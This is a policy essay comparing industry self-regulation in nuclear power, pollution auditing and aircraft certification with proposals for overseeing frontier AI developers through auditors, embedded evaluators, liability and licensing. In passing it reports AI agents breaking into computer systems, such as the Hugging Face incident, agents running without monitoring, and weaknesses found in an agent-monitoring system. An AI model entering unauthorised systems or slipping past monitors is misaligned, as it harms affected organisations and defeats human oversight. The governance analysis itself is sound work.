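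The nuclear industry also had an advantage few others share, because most of its members were regulated utilities that hardly competed with one another. An engineer could explain a mistake to another company without helping a rival. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for oil drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that the body's evaluations might go to insurers and government regulators. Oil & Gas Journal welcomed the idea but warned that oil companies would worry about exposing trade secrets and that joint action might break competition law. The industry set up a safety centre inside its main lobbying association, although the commission had advised against giving that association the job.

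Even INPO can miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, who sends the results to the state regulator. The formal safeguards are that auditors need a new certificate every two years, cannot work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for false reports.

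*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that many of the measurements were false. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the necessary tests cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings had falsely shown pollution below the legal limit. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would look plausible and not attract attention.

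With the state regulator's help, the researchers tested a different arrangement for two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories, which had to accept a randomly assigned auditor paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

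False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An auditor known for leniency attracted customers under the old rules, but under the new ones leniency brought no extra business and a recheck might expose it.

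Much of the falsehood in Gujarat was apparently deliberate, which may have made it easier to stop. The same changes might do less to remove a sincere bias, like the one in the experiment by Moore and colleagues.

Six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

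Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because truthful audits made factories clean up mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. According to its records, the regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases when the factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was less than 50 percent over.

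The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that some of the changes would not work alone. For example, an auditor who expected rechecks would still have a reason to be lenient if the factory could choose whether to rehire the auditor's firm.

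### Random workplace inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, so researchers could study government inspections much as doctors test a drug. Levine (2012) described the results to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. He and his colleagues Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson had matched 409 inspected companies with 409 similar ones that could have been inspected but were not.

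An inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The benefit seemed to last for at least five years. The inspected companies were no more likely to close, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or wages. A loss of more than about half a percent of jobs is unlikely, but the evidence on sales is much less precise and is compatible with either a fall or a rise of more than 8 percent.

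The researchers counted injuries from compensation claims because companies' safety logs can be unreliable. In the late 1980s the federal safety agency fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates that very large factories reported then more than doubled. This was probably because the factories recorded more of their injuries, not because they had become more dangerous.

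The study covered single-site companies with at least ten employees, and it did not compare inspections with self-regulation. It shows that inspectors can make workplaces safer when they enforce rules about familiar dangers, but it provides little evidence on whether they could make a technology safer when experts do not yet understand its dangers.

Levine also warned Congress about the evidence for voluntary schemes. The federal government's Voluntary Protection Programs reward workplaces for good safety management, and their members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries. But a workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in, so the members would look safe even if the programmes achieved nothing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored well in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, but they may likewise have been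 more careful, or simply more open, before they joined.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In aircraft certification, a powerful regulator relies on checkers whom the manufacturer pays. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees make many of the necessary findings on its behalf. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. The FAA has delegated work this way for decades, and flying became much safer over that time, so delegation does not inevitably lead to disaster.

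Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The transportation committee of the House of Representatives investigated, and its final report in 2020 described a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

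The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The survey does not prove that pressure kept them silent, since they may have thought that Boeing had dealt with the problem or that reporting it was someone else's job.

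The FAA's legal power was of little use while the agency lacked the information that would have led it to act. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and made it illegal for their managers to interfere, but the employees still work for Boeing.

### How AI developers compare

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know what a company is doing and do not share its interests. King later added, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes give members a forum for revising the rules. The other cases suggest that self-regulation also works better when people can count failures and when one company's failure hurts the others.

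| Condition | Nuclear plants in INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | Boeing's certification staff | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can punish failure | Yes | Yes for breaking the law, no for breaking the codes | Yes, but poorly informed | Some power, with unclear criteria |
| Checkers independent of the company they check | Partly; all the companies fund INPO | No | No | Not under the White House accord |
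| Failures that people can count | Yes | Yes | Yes, but crashes are rare | Only some |
| A shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Weaker | Partial |

Responsible Care met the conditions of a shared reputation and good data but still failed to reduce pollution, so those two conditions are not enough. There are too few cases to say exactly which combination is necessary.

AI developers do face some government power. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wrote in August 2026 that three states had passed laws on safety frameworks and that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, under criteria the group called "unspecified" (ARI 2026). A nuclear operator that ignored the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could expect trouble from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An AI company cannot tell whether officials will care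 if it ignores its auditor, or whether they will allow a release if it follows the auditor's advice.

Companies choose and hire the accord's external auditors, much as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. Rechecking the auditors' work would be easier for AI, because a second evaluator could rerun a fifth of the tests on the same model, whereas the engineers in Gujarat had to return to a factory whose emissions changed from day to day. Finding enough auditors would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model well.

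It would also be harder to tell which auditor was right. Engineers can measure the waste in a water sample, but no instrument can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate. An accuracy bonus could reward auditors for reporting test results correctly, but not for interpreting them correctly.

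Some AI failures can be counted, but a catastrophe may be countable only after it is too late to learn from it. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged in 2026 could serve as frequent warnings that something worse might happen, as unplanned shutdowns do in nuclear power. For that, companies would need a common definition of an incident and would have to report how much their agents had been used, since a company with ten times as many agents should expect more incidents. They would also have to search equally hard. Anthropic found its cases by going back through old test runs, and a company that never looked would report fewer.

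The AI industry most resembles nuclear power in that its companies share a reputation. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters in organisations, argues in Live Science that AI companies are "hostages of one another", because a serious accident at one could discredit them all. He proposes that they examine one another's models before release, with the government ready to enforce the results. Elon Musk has suggested something similar. The accord followed failures at several companies, which is some evidence that they share a reputation in Washington.

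AI developers depend less on each other's reputations with customers than nuclear operators did. A business that stopped trusting OpenAI could switch to Anthropic, so one developer's scandal could benefit another. A household in 1979 could not choose a different nuclear operator, and public anger at one operator threatened the rest. AI companies also have valuable secrets to protect from the rivals who would inspect them. The oil industry had the same worry about copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body.

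Lawfare notes that every major AI developer except Musk's xAI belongs to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But a company can leave the Forum and go on selling its models, whereas a nuclear operator that left INPO would have had trouble insuring its plants and would have faced a suspicious regulator.

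## Dividing the work between engineers, companies and law

Independent checks made Gujarat's audits more honest, and a powerful regulator probably helped nuclear operators to police one another. Suppose that a developer needed neither, because its engineers are honest and expert and do not care about money or beating their rivals. They have built a model that they expect to save 30,000 lives by helping doctors find new treatments, but they also see a 1 percent chance that it will cause a disaster that kills a million people. Their estimates are as good as anyone could make them. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so on average the model would save a net 20,000. Should the company alone decide whether to release it?

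### Distrust and authority

Profit, pressure to race competitors and engineers' shares in their companies all support the argument that developers will probably judge badly, so somebody else should check them. That argument does not apply to this company, because it judges well.

Even if the risk estimate is accurate, there is still the question of who has the authority to accept the risk. The people who might die have not agreed to it, many of them would never need the new treatments, and they cannot dismiss those who made the decision. A surgeon who knows that an operation carries a 1 percent risk of death still needs the patient's consent.

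A developer cannot ask everyone for permission to release a model, because a single refusal would stop the release. The nearest practical substitute is a decision by officials whom the public can question and vote out. They don't need to approve every model, but they can set limits. Airlines, for example, fly over houses without asking the residents, but within limits set by legislators and regulators.

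Better auditors or stronger whistleblower protection would make a company's decisions more accurate but would not give the public any say in them. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this argument. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he is "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people are making these decisions.

The argument from authority is much weaker when only willing adults bear the risk, as when a novelist tries an unreliable writing tool. National laws only partly satisfy it, since a disaster could kill people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in American elections. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, which might help a little. Even without such an agreement, members of Congress would answer to some of the people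 at risk.

### What experts can settle

One objection to letting politicians decide is that engineers may understand the risk better than anyone else. Few legislators could explain how a company trains a model, and voters often fear dramatic dangers more than common ones. Politicians could therefore make worse decisions than engineers would.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wrote that we should be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

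Suppose engineers run an AI agent 3,000 times and it never enters a system it has no permission to use. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), they can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time, provided the tests resemble real use. That is good enough for an agent that books restaurants. But at a failure rate just below 0.1 percent, an agent that carries out a million tasks a year in a hospital network would fail nearly a thousand times a year. The engineers can calculate the 0.1 percent limit, but they can't use statistics alone to decide whether it is low enough or whether 95 percent confidence is high enough.

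Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has decided that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey's advice is still sensible for developers, but Rudner's point suggests that whoever makes the decision should see the evidence as well as the number. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over its risk report was partly about how much proof a claim of low risk needs.

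Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argue in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than accepting a risk on its own. A 1 percent chance of disaster might be acceptable if the only alternative were a careless rival's model with a 3 percent chance. It would be much harder to accept if six months of further work could cut it to 0.2 percent. Whoever lists the options therefore has a lot of influence over the decision. A developer that considers only two options, releasing its model or letting a worse company go first, has almost decided to release. A government could add an option that no single company has, which is to make them all wait.

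Fischhoff and colleagues also compared three ways of deciding which risks are acceptable: trusting professionals, using the risks society already tolerates as a guide, and applying formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. They concluded that all three involve value judgements and that none is good enough alone.

The objection is still right about the estimates, since it would be foolish for a legislature to vote on the probability of a disaster. Legislators may also let experts decide which risks are acceptable, as they do when they create a drug regulator. But the legislators set the experts' task and its limits, and they can take it back. A developer's engineers were appointed only by their employer.

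### Profit within rules that others make

The economist Milton Friedman described a division of labour between business and government in his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that executives should make as much money as they can while obeying the law and ethical custom. If they spend shareholders' money on cutting pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify, they are in effect levying a tax and choosing how to spend it, which Friedman thought was a job for elected officials.

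Friedman's argument against asking companies to do good also counts against letting them decide how much danger the public should face. An executive who accepts a 1 percent chance of disaster on everyone's behalf is making public policy without having been elected. Friedman disliked most regulation and might well have opposed a licensing system for AI, but his view of business is plausible only if someone else has written adequate rules.

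The political philosopher John Rawls explained why even scrupulous companies need such rules. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later work, he argued that many transactions that are each fair can add up to an unfair result that nobody intended or could have foreseen. Society therefore needs background institutions, such as tax and property law, to keep correcting the result. People and companies can then pursue their own aims without working out how each bargain affects everyone else.

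Rawls's reasoning about wealth and opportunity also applies to risk. If ten developers each released a model with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 percent. Each developer might be able to defend its own 1 percent, but none would have decided that 10 percent was acceptable, and none could have changed it much alone.

Laws often arrive late, though, and Friedman has little advice for a company in the meantime beyond following custom and being honest. Joseph Heath offers some further guidance in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), arguing that society lets companies seek profit because competition usually makes them produce what people want at a reasonable price. He thinks this justification fails when a company profits from a market failure, for example by shifting costs onto outsiders or exploiting its customers'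 ignorance, so companies should not profit in these ways even where it is legal. On this view, a developer may charge whatever customers will pay for a better model, but it may not skip a safety test when strangers would bear the harm.

### Conscience, and who writes the rules

Dividing the work this way may seem to excuse companies from having a conscience, since a manager could release a dangerous model and say that the regulator had approved it. Some evidence suggests that formal penalties can weaken people's sense of obligation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The parents apparently began to treat lateness as something they could buy. A small fine for lateness is not much like a ban on releasing a model, but the result is a reason to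 prefer rules that stop dangerous releases over rules that only fine companies for them.

Legal rules could not work without conscientious engineers, because a regulator cannot act on what a company's staff do not tell it, as the Boeing case showed. The law can also set a minimum and leave companies free to do better. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although the accord would have allowed its release.

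A careful company may lead its rivals to take more care. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job. This kind of influence could spread a cheap precaution quickly, but it would probably do less to spread one that costs billions.

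Companies' role in writing the rules is a harder problem. Friedman and Rawls both assume that the rules come from somebody else. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) reports that Microsoft supported a facial recognition law in Washington state that provided for optional audits, while many campaigners wanted to ban the police from using the technology. The paper argues that a weak law can be as harmful as none, because it makes the industry's existing conduct look legitimate.

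In September, President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Probably none ever have, and the rules that AI developers propose would leave them in business. The proposals may still be good, but this is a reason to look for what they omit.

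Legislators cannot sensibly exclude developers from the discussion, because developers know most about the technology. Heath's list of companies' duties suggests a reasonable limit on developers' influence, since it includes not opposing regulation that corrects a market failure. A developer could therefore tell Congress that a proposed test would not work, but it should not lobby against a good test because the test would be expensive to pass. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell the two apart, which is one way regulatory capture can begin.

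### Who would do what

The table gives one possible division of labour, with an AI agent that might enter other organisations' computers as the example.

| Who | Main task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Decides how much risk developers may impose, and sets the penalties | Requires agents to stay within the systems they have permission to use |
| Regulator | Turns the law into standards, licenses evaluators and blocks models that fail | Chooses the highest failure rate it will allow and how much proof it needs |
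| Independent evaluator | Checks the developer's evidence and reports to the regulator | Repeats the tests and reads the agents' logs |
| Company | Designs safeguards, pays for tests, and decides whether to release what the law permits | Fixes the agent, or abandons it |
| Engineer | Estimates the danger honestly and reports problems | Explains which tests the agent might have recognised as tests |
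| Court | Reviews the regulator's decisions and compensates victims | Hears the developer's appeal, and later any lawsuit over a break-in |

Most of the technical work stays with the company. Schuett and colleagues favour this kind of arrangement because they assume developers are best placed to invent safety practices, while regulators are better at judging whether a practice is adequate than at writing detailed rules. They recommend that legislators start with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated. Principles last longer but need skilled staff to enforce them, so Schuett and colleagues also want governments to build that expertise urgently.

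The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that people exaggerate how much expertise officials need to regulate AI. In *ML people*, she argues that the best companies in an industry work out how to make safe products, and that conferences and trade magazines record what they do. Officials only have to judge whether a company's documents prove that it followed standard practice, or best practice if it is a leading company, and they don't need to be "AI geniuses" to do that. A company that did not follow the required practice could face a fine or have to pay for the damage.

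Bryson is right about many failures. Some agents at Anthropic ran without monitoring, and an inspector could notice that kind of failure in a company's records without knowing how to build an agent. It is harder to tell from documents whether a monitoring system works. Certified chemical plants, for example, had the required procedures but polluted about as much as before. There may also be no good standard for checking the most advanced models, which is a problem for Sharma's licensing plan too.

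### Lawsuits and regulation

Courts can already make companies pay for some kinds of harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, identifies four considerations that affect the choice between this liability and regulation. Liability works better when companies know much more than officials about the risks and precautions, because poorly informed officials will write bad rules. It is also cheaper to run, since courts have to act only when somebody has been harmed. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to anyone.

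Liability works well when a chatbot misinforms a customer about a refund, because the company can afford to pay and the customer knows whom to blame. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals in several countries, the damage might exceed everything its developer owned (the judgement-proof problem), and investigators might never learn which model the criminals had used. Both possibilities favour regulation. But the developer would know far more than officials about how to prevent such an attack, which favours liability. For many risks like this, neither liability nor regulation would be enough alone, and Shavell concluded that society should generally use them together.

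Amodei agrees. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that AI regulation "should not weaken" existing liability, and that a company should not escape a lawsuit merely because it complied with the regulations. Suppose a regulator required every developer to spend $50 million on security tests. That might be enough for most models but too little for one that controls power stations, and its developer would probably realise this before the regulator did. The developer would have much less reason to spend more if complying with the rule protected it from lawsuits.

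Companies can fairly object that they would face two standards, and that a court might define one of them only after an accident. Amodei's version limits the problem because a company would be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, though a careful developer might still have to prove its care to a jury after an accident.

### Private regulators and how to pay them

Governments may struggle to hire enough people who can test advanced models. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes licensing private regulators to do this work. The government would set a goal, such as a maximum number of break-ins per million hours that agents work, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would devise their own methods and compete for customers, so they would have reason to find better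 and cheaper tests. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that let its customers miss the goal.

A developer could dismiss a strict private regulator but would have to hire another licensed one, which is an advantage over a voluntary audit. However, the developer would still choose which one to hire, so lenient regulators might win the most business, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat before the experiment. The system would work only if the government noticed and punished leniency.

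The government could also defeat its own purpose by paying private regulators in the wrong way. *Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova and colleagues, models this problem, assuming that companies and regulators tend to copy strategies that have earned others more. One natural scheme is to pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. But if regulators invest in good tests, developers learn to behave and there is nobody left to catch. The regulators then earn nothing from the tests and stop investing in them, so developers can be reckless again.

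Bova and colleagues would instead pay regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. A regulator would then keep its income when its tests deterred developers from behaving unsafely. This result comes from a model and has not been tested in a trial like Gujarat's. The scheme also depends on the government discovering what regulators missed. Officials could repeat a sample of the tests for break-ins, but if a regulator overlooked a small chance of catastrophe, officials might never find out, or might find out only when the catastrophe happened.

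A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator would still know that it might lose next year's contract if the report were unfavourable.

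### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested models through the same kind of access customers have, so they could not see how a developer's own staff used a model or whether anyone was watching its agents. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

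The early trials at AI companies were small but useful. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators could not question the model involved or get direct access to some of the relevant data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

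Six METR researchers have had almost the same access at Anthropic as its own staff since mid-October, according to the Italian report *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* in Punto Informatico. Altman has promised similar access at OpenAI. Mowshowitz writes that developers have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage the risk to those secrets by vetting evaluators, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

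Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would say whether the missing material affected the conclusions. Evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to the developer's board. As the system matured, they would also go to a government body if the developer still did nothing.

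That last step would make a large difference. In his September essay, Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors represent an authority that can act against the bank. METR's researchers are at Anthropic by invitation. They can correct the company's estimate of a risk, which helps address the argument from distrust, but they can't decide that the risk is too high. They also depend on employees feeling free to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made its staff more cautious.

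### The developers' own proposals

Amodei's proposals have become stricter as AI has advanced. In 2025, Anthropic supported transparency laws, at a time when Amodei thought nobody yet knew enough to write good safety rules. By June 2026, he wanted binding regulation like that for aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring tests for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three) and letting the government block models that failed.

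In September he called for slower progress. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as those that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed putting evaluators inside every leading company, letting companies in democracies agree on common limits, and seeking agreement with other governments. The second step needs government help because some agreements between competitors to slow down could be legally difficult.

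His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, describes them in detail.

| Principle | What the law would require | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before release, and also when a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally; public reports of serious incidents | A company could write a long report that reveals little |
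| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or bodies it licenses; a power to block release, training or internal use | Somebody has to define an unacceptable risk |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Companies want to protect trade secrets |
| Speed limit | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which officials could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | Progress between the waits could still be very fast |
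| Pacing | A power to block models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards | There is no agreed measure of capability |

Anthropic already follows parts of this voluntarily. It has begun to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But only law can give officials the power to block a company's models, and that power would answer the argument from authority.

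The October draft bill was much weaker than what Amodei's essay called for. Officials could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an evaluator who saw such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to convince a federal judge. No other agency could act. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, whereas the essay says states should be free to go further in most areas.

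Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI liked the essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", according to Common Dreams. He pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported, and he predicts that it will keep opposing strong laws. Anthropic may have had an honest reason for involving a judge. Export restrictions forced it to suspend access to two of its models for more than two weeks in June, and Amodei had already asked for protection against arbitrary or politically biased decisions. That could justify a right of appeal, but it does not explain the very high threshold or the limits on state law. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities, so the bills that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

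On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman suggested a different kind of limit. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested using perplexity to measure ability. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

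Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, published his company's scores four days later and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit on perplexity would encourage reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

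Kaplan's criticism is persuasive about perplexity, but it doesn't refute the broader idea of a limit. Anthropic has the same problem, because Amodei's principle of pacing also requires somebody to measure capability. The larger weakness in OpenAI's proposal is that the developers would agree on the limits themselves. Their agreement might reduce the pressure to race, but they would still be deciding how much danger everyone else should accept.

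Some critics think no such scheme can work. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to judging models one at a time, because nobody knows how to predict what a model might do. Companies could then continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The argument from authority implies that the public's representatives should choose between Amodei's plan and a ban, and they could reasonably choose a ban if they thought the evaluators' tests were worthless.

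### One release decision under two systems

Suppose a developer's new agent twice enters a computer system it has no permission to use in 1,000 test runs. The engineers change its training and repeat the tests, and this time it never does. A competitor will launch a similar product in three weeks.

The 1,000 runs without a failure are only limited evidence that the change worked. The agent failed 0.2 percent of the time before the change, so even if the change had achieved nothing, the engineers would have had about a 14 percent chance of seeing no failures. They can be 95 percent confident only that the agent now fails less than 0.3 percent of the time, which does not rule out the old rate.

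Under the White House accord, the company's monitoring has worked because it found the two intrusions. An internal team then checks that somebody has fixed the problem. The external auditor assesses whether the controls and monitoring are "operating as intended", a phrase from the accord quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The auditor could truthfully say that they are, since the system caught both intrusions, without judging whether the agent is safe enough to sell. The board's committee must make sure that managers deal with any problem the auditor finds, but the company decides how much proof to require. The committee might insist on more tests. If it did not, the company could release the agent before its competitor's launch without breaking any of its promises, and none of the four layers would require it to publish the test results.

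Now suppose that Congress has passed a law based on Amodei's principles, and that the regulator requires 95 percent confidence that an agent makes fewer than one intrusion in 10,000 runs. By the same rule of thumb, the developer needs 30,000 runs without an intrusion, and a licensed evaluator has to confirm them. If the developer cannot supply them in three weeks, it misses its launch date. Its competitor has to meet the same standard, so the developer is less likely to lose customers by waiting. The developer can challenge a refusal in court. If the agent passes and later breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can still sue, and the regulator's approval alone is not a defense.

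A statute with a higher threshold might change very little. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would license independent assessors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, but only in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN). Two intrusions in 1,000 runs would probably not meet that test or the one in Anthropic's October draft, so under either bill the company might release the agent on the same day as under the accord.

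The main difference is who has to prove what. Under the law based on Amodei's principles, the developer must show that its agent is safe enough, as an aircraft maker must before selling a new aeroplane. Under the October draft, the government must show that the agent is about to cause a catastrophe. When the evidence is as unclear as 1,000 clean runs, whoever has to prove the case will usually lose. A developer's engineers can say how unclear the evidence is, but the legislature should decide who loses because of it.

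## Whether lawmakers and regulators would do better

A law that let officials block dangerous models would depend heavily on those officials, who have incentives of their own. Politicians need votes and donations. A regulator who approves a model that hurts people can expect a public inquiry, but if the regulator delays one that would have saved patients, their families will probably never know. Since developers gain by releasing early and regulators are often safer refusing, we should expect developers to release some models too soon and regulators to hold some back unnecessarily.

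Government supervision can work. California's random workplace inspections reduced injuries with no detectable loss of jobs, although those inspectors enforced rules about familiar dangers. Critics of AI regulation think that officials know too little, act too slowly and would come to serve the largest companies, and that strict rules would let China or less careful firms take the lead.

### Regulatory capture

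Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it should restrain, and David Sacks accuses the developers of seeking it. In September 2026, after Amodei proposed slowing AI development and Altman agreed, Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" on the most advanced AI and could simply slow down. He argued that they did not need an exemption from competition law, which would let them "form a cartel", or an approval process that replaced product liability. If they insisted on getting their preferred rules first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post.

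Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can. A $5 million audit would take 1 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The column compares AI with the airlines, which captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that decided who could fly which routes. The board never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

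That history is a better argument against letting officials decide who may compete than against safety rules. The board controlled routes and fares, while the FAA regulated safety. Congress kept the FAA when it deregulated routes and fares in 1978. Legislators can also exempt small companies from some rules, as California has done with its strictest duties, though the exemption would also cover a small company that builds a dangerous model.

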